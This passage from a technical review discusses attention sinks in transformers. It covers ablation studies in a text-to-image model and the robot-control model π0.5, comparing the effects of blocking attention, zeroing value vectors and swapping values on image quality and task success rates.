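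The comparison with random tokens may overstate how much more sinks matter than other tokens. The sequence contains many more image tokens than text tokens, so if the random tokens were drawn from the whole sequence, most were image patches. A single patch describes a small area, while any word of the prompt can influence the whole picture. When Wu and Summa blocked only the sinks among the image tokens, LPIPS was 0.037, compared with 0.160 for the sinks among the text tokens. Blocking random text tokens would show whether text sinks matter more than other text tokens.

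Blocking more tokens lowered HPS-v2, a score trained to predict which pictures people prefer. Blocking the top ten sinks lowered it by 0.005 more than blocking ten random tokens, and with 50 tokens the difference was 0.020. CLIP-T showed no clear change at either number. If a test measures the wrong thing, a model can therefore appear not to need its sinks.

Blocking alone can't show whether these sinks are no-ops or broadcasts. Wu and Summa also replaced value vectors with zeros or averages and saw no loss of quality, but they did this to the first token, which is almost never the most attended one in this model. Repeating the test on the actual sinks would be informative, especially with values from a different prompt.

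### A short but influential value vector in a robot-control model

In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on the relevant tokens in π0.5, a model that controls robots from camera images and a written instruction. The model plans 50 actions at a time by gradually removing noise from 50 action tokens. The robot carries out the first five actions, and then the model plans again. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) had called the first and last action tokens sinks because they attract extra attention.

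That name is misleading if it suggests a no-op. Together, the first and last action tokens receive 5.4% of the attention among action tokens, compared with 4.0% under an even split. The excess comes from the model's position encoding, and it disappears at most noise levels when the researchers remove this encoding from the relevant layers. These two tokens have value vectors about as long as those of other action tokens, and they make contributions to the attention output that are about 50% larger than average.

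The start marker that precedes the images looks much more like a sink. In layer 1, counting from 0, it receives 78% of the attention from action tokens. Its value vector there has a length of 0.73, compared with typical lengths of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for words. It also has massive activations.

Zheng and colleagues changed both kinds of token and, for each change, ran 250 simulated episodes of tasks such as opening a drawer or closing a fridge. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the success rate, in percentage points. The unmodified policy succeeded in 113 episodes in the first set and 107 in the second.

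| Change | First and last action tokens | Start marker |
|---|---|---|
| Attention blocked | +3.2 | +3.6 |
| Value set to zero | +2.8 | +13.2 |
| Value from another observation | −3.6 | 0.0 |

The replacement for the action tokens kept the original length and changed only the direction. Using values from two other observations lowered success by 7.2 and 3.2 points. The same replacement on the third and fourth action tokens lowered success by 28.4 points, so the policy depends much less on what the first and last tokens supply. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the robot carries out the third and fourth actions but never the last one. The average also combines tasks whose changes ranged from −18 to +14 points.

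The start marker is more relevant to the no-op reading, because its short value vector doesn't make it inert. Zeroing the value changed the planned actions by a median of 0.238, on a scale where two plans from different random noise differ by about 0.33. Swapping in the marker's value from another observation changed them by 0.003 or less. The marker therefore supplies a constant that the model's output depends on, even though its value in layer 1 is short enough for a no-op by Fesser and colleagues' cutoff. In layer 0, its value vector is about half as long as a typical image token's, so part of the effect could come from that layer.

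Blocking the marker changed the plan by only 0.036, less than zeroing its value did, which is the opposite of the pattern for no-op sinks in vision transformers. Zheng and colleagues found that blocking disturbs the immediate attention output almost twice as much as zeroing, so the redistributed attention does not simply replace what the marker supplied. Later layers or denoising steps must reduce the disturbance, though nobody has explained how. The size of a change inside one layer is evidently a poor predictor of its effect on the final output.

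Oddly, the policy did better without the constant. In a second run, zeroing the value raised success by 6.0 points instead of 13.2, and the interval barely excluded zero. Halving the value raised success by 5.6 points. Two runs of the same unmodified policy disagree on 7% to 11% of episodes, because small numerical differences change how the robot makes contact with objects. The gain also comes from only one trained model on a few household tasks. The result shows at least that a model can depend on a sink's constant without benefiting from it.

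When Zheng and colleagues made each action token divide its attention to the action tokens equally among all 50, the planned actions became almost identical, with only 2.4% of their usual spread. Success on three tasks fell from 39% to 4%. So mixing can destroy the differences between tokens in this model, as the over-mixing theory predicts. But blocking the start marker left 98.7% of the spread. An attention pattern that depended only on the distance between two actions, and was otherwise the same for every input, kept 75% of the spread and did no measurable harm to success on the same tasks. The action tokens in π0.5 seem to stay distinct because of which action tokens they attend to, with little contribution from the sink.
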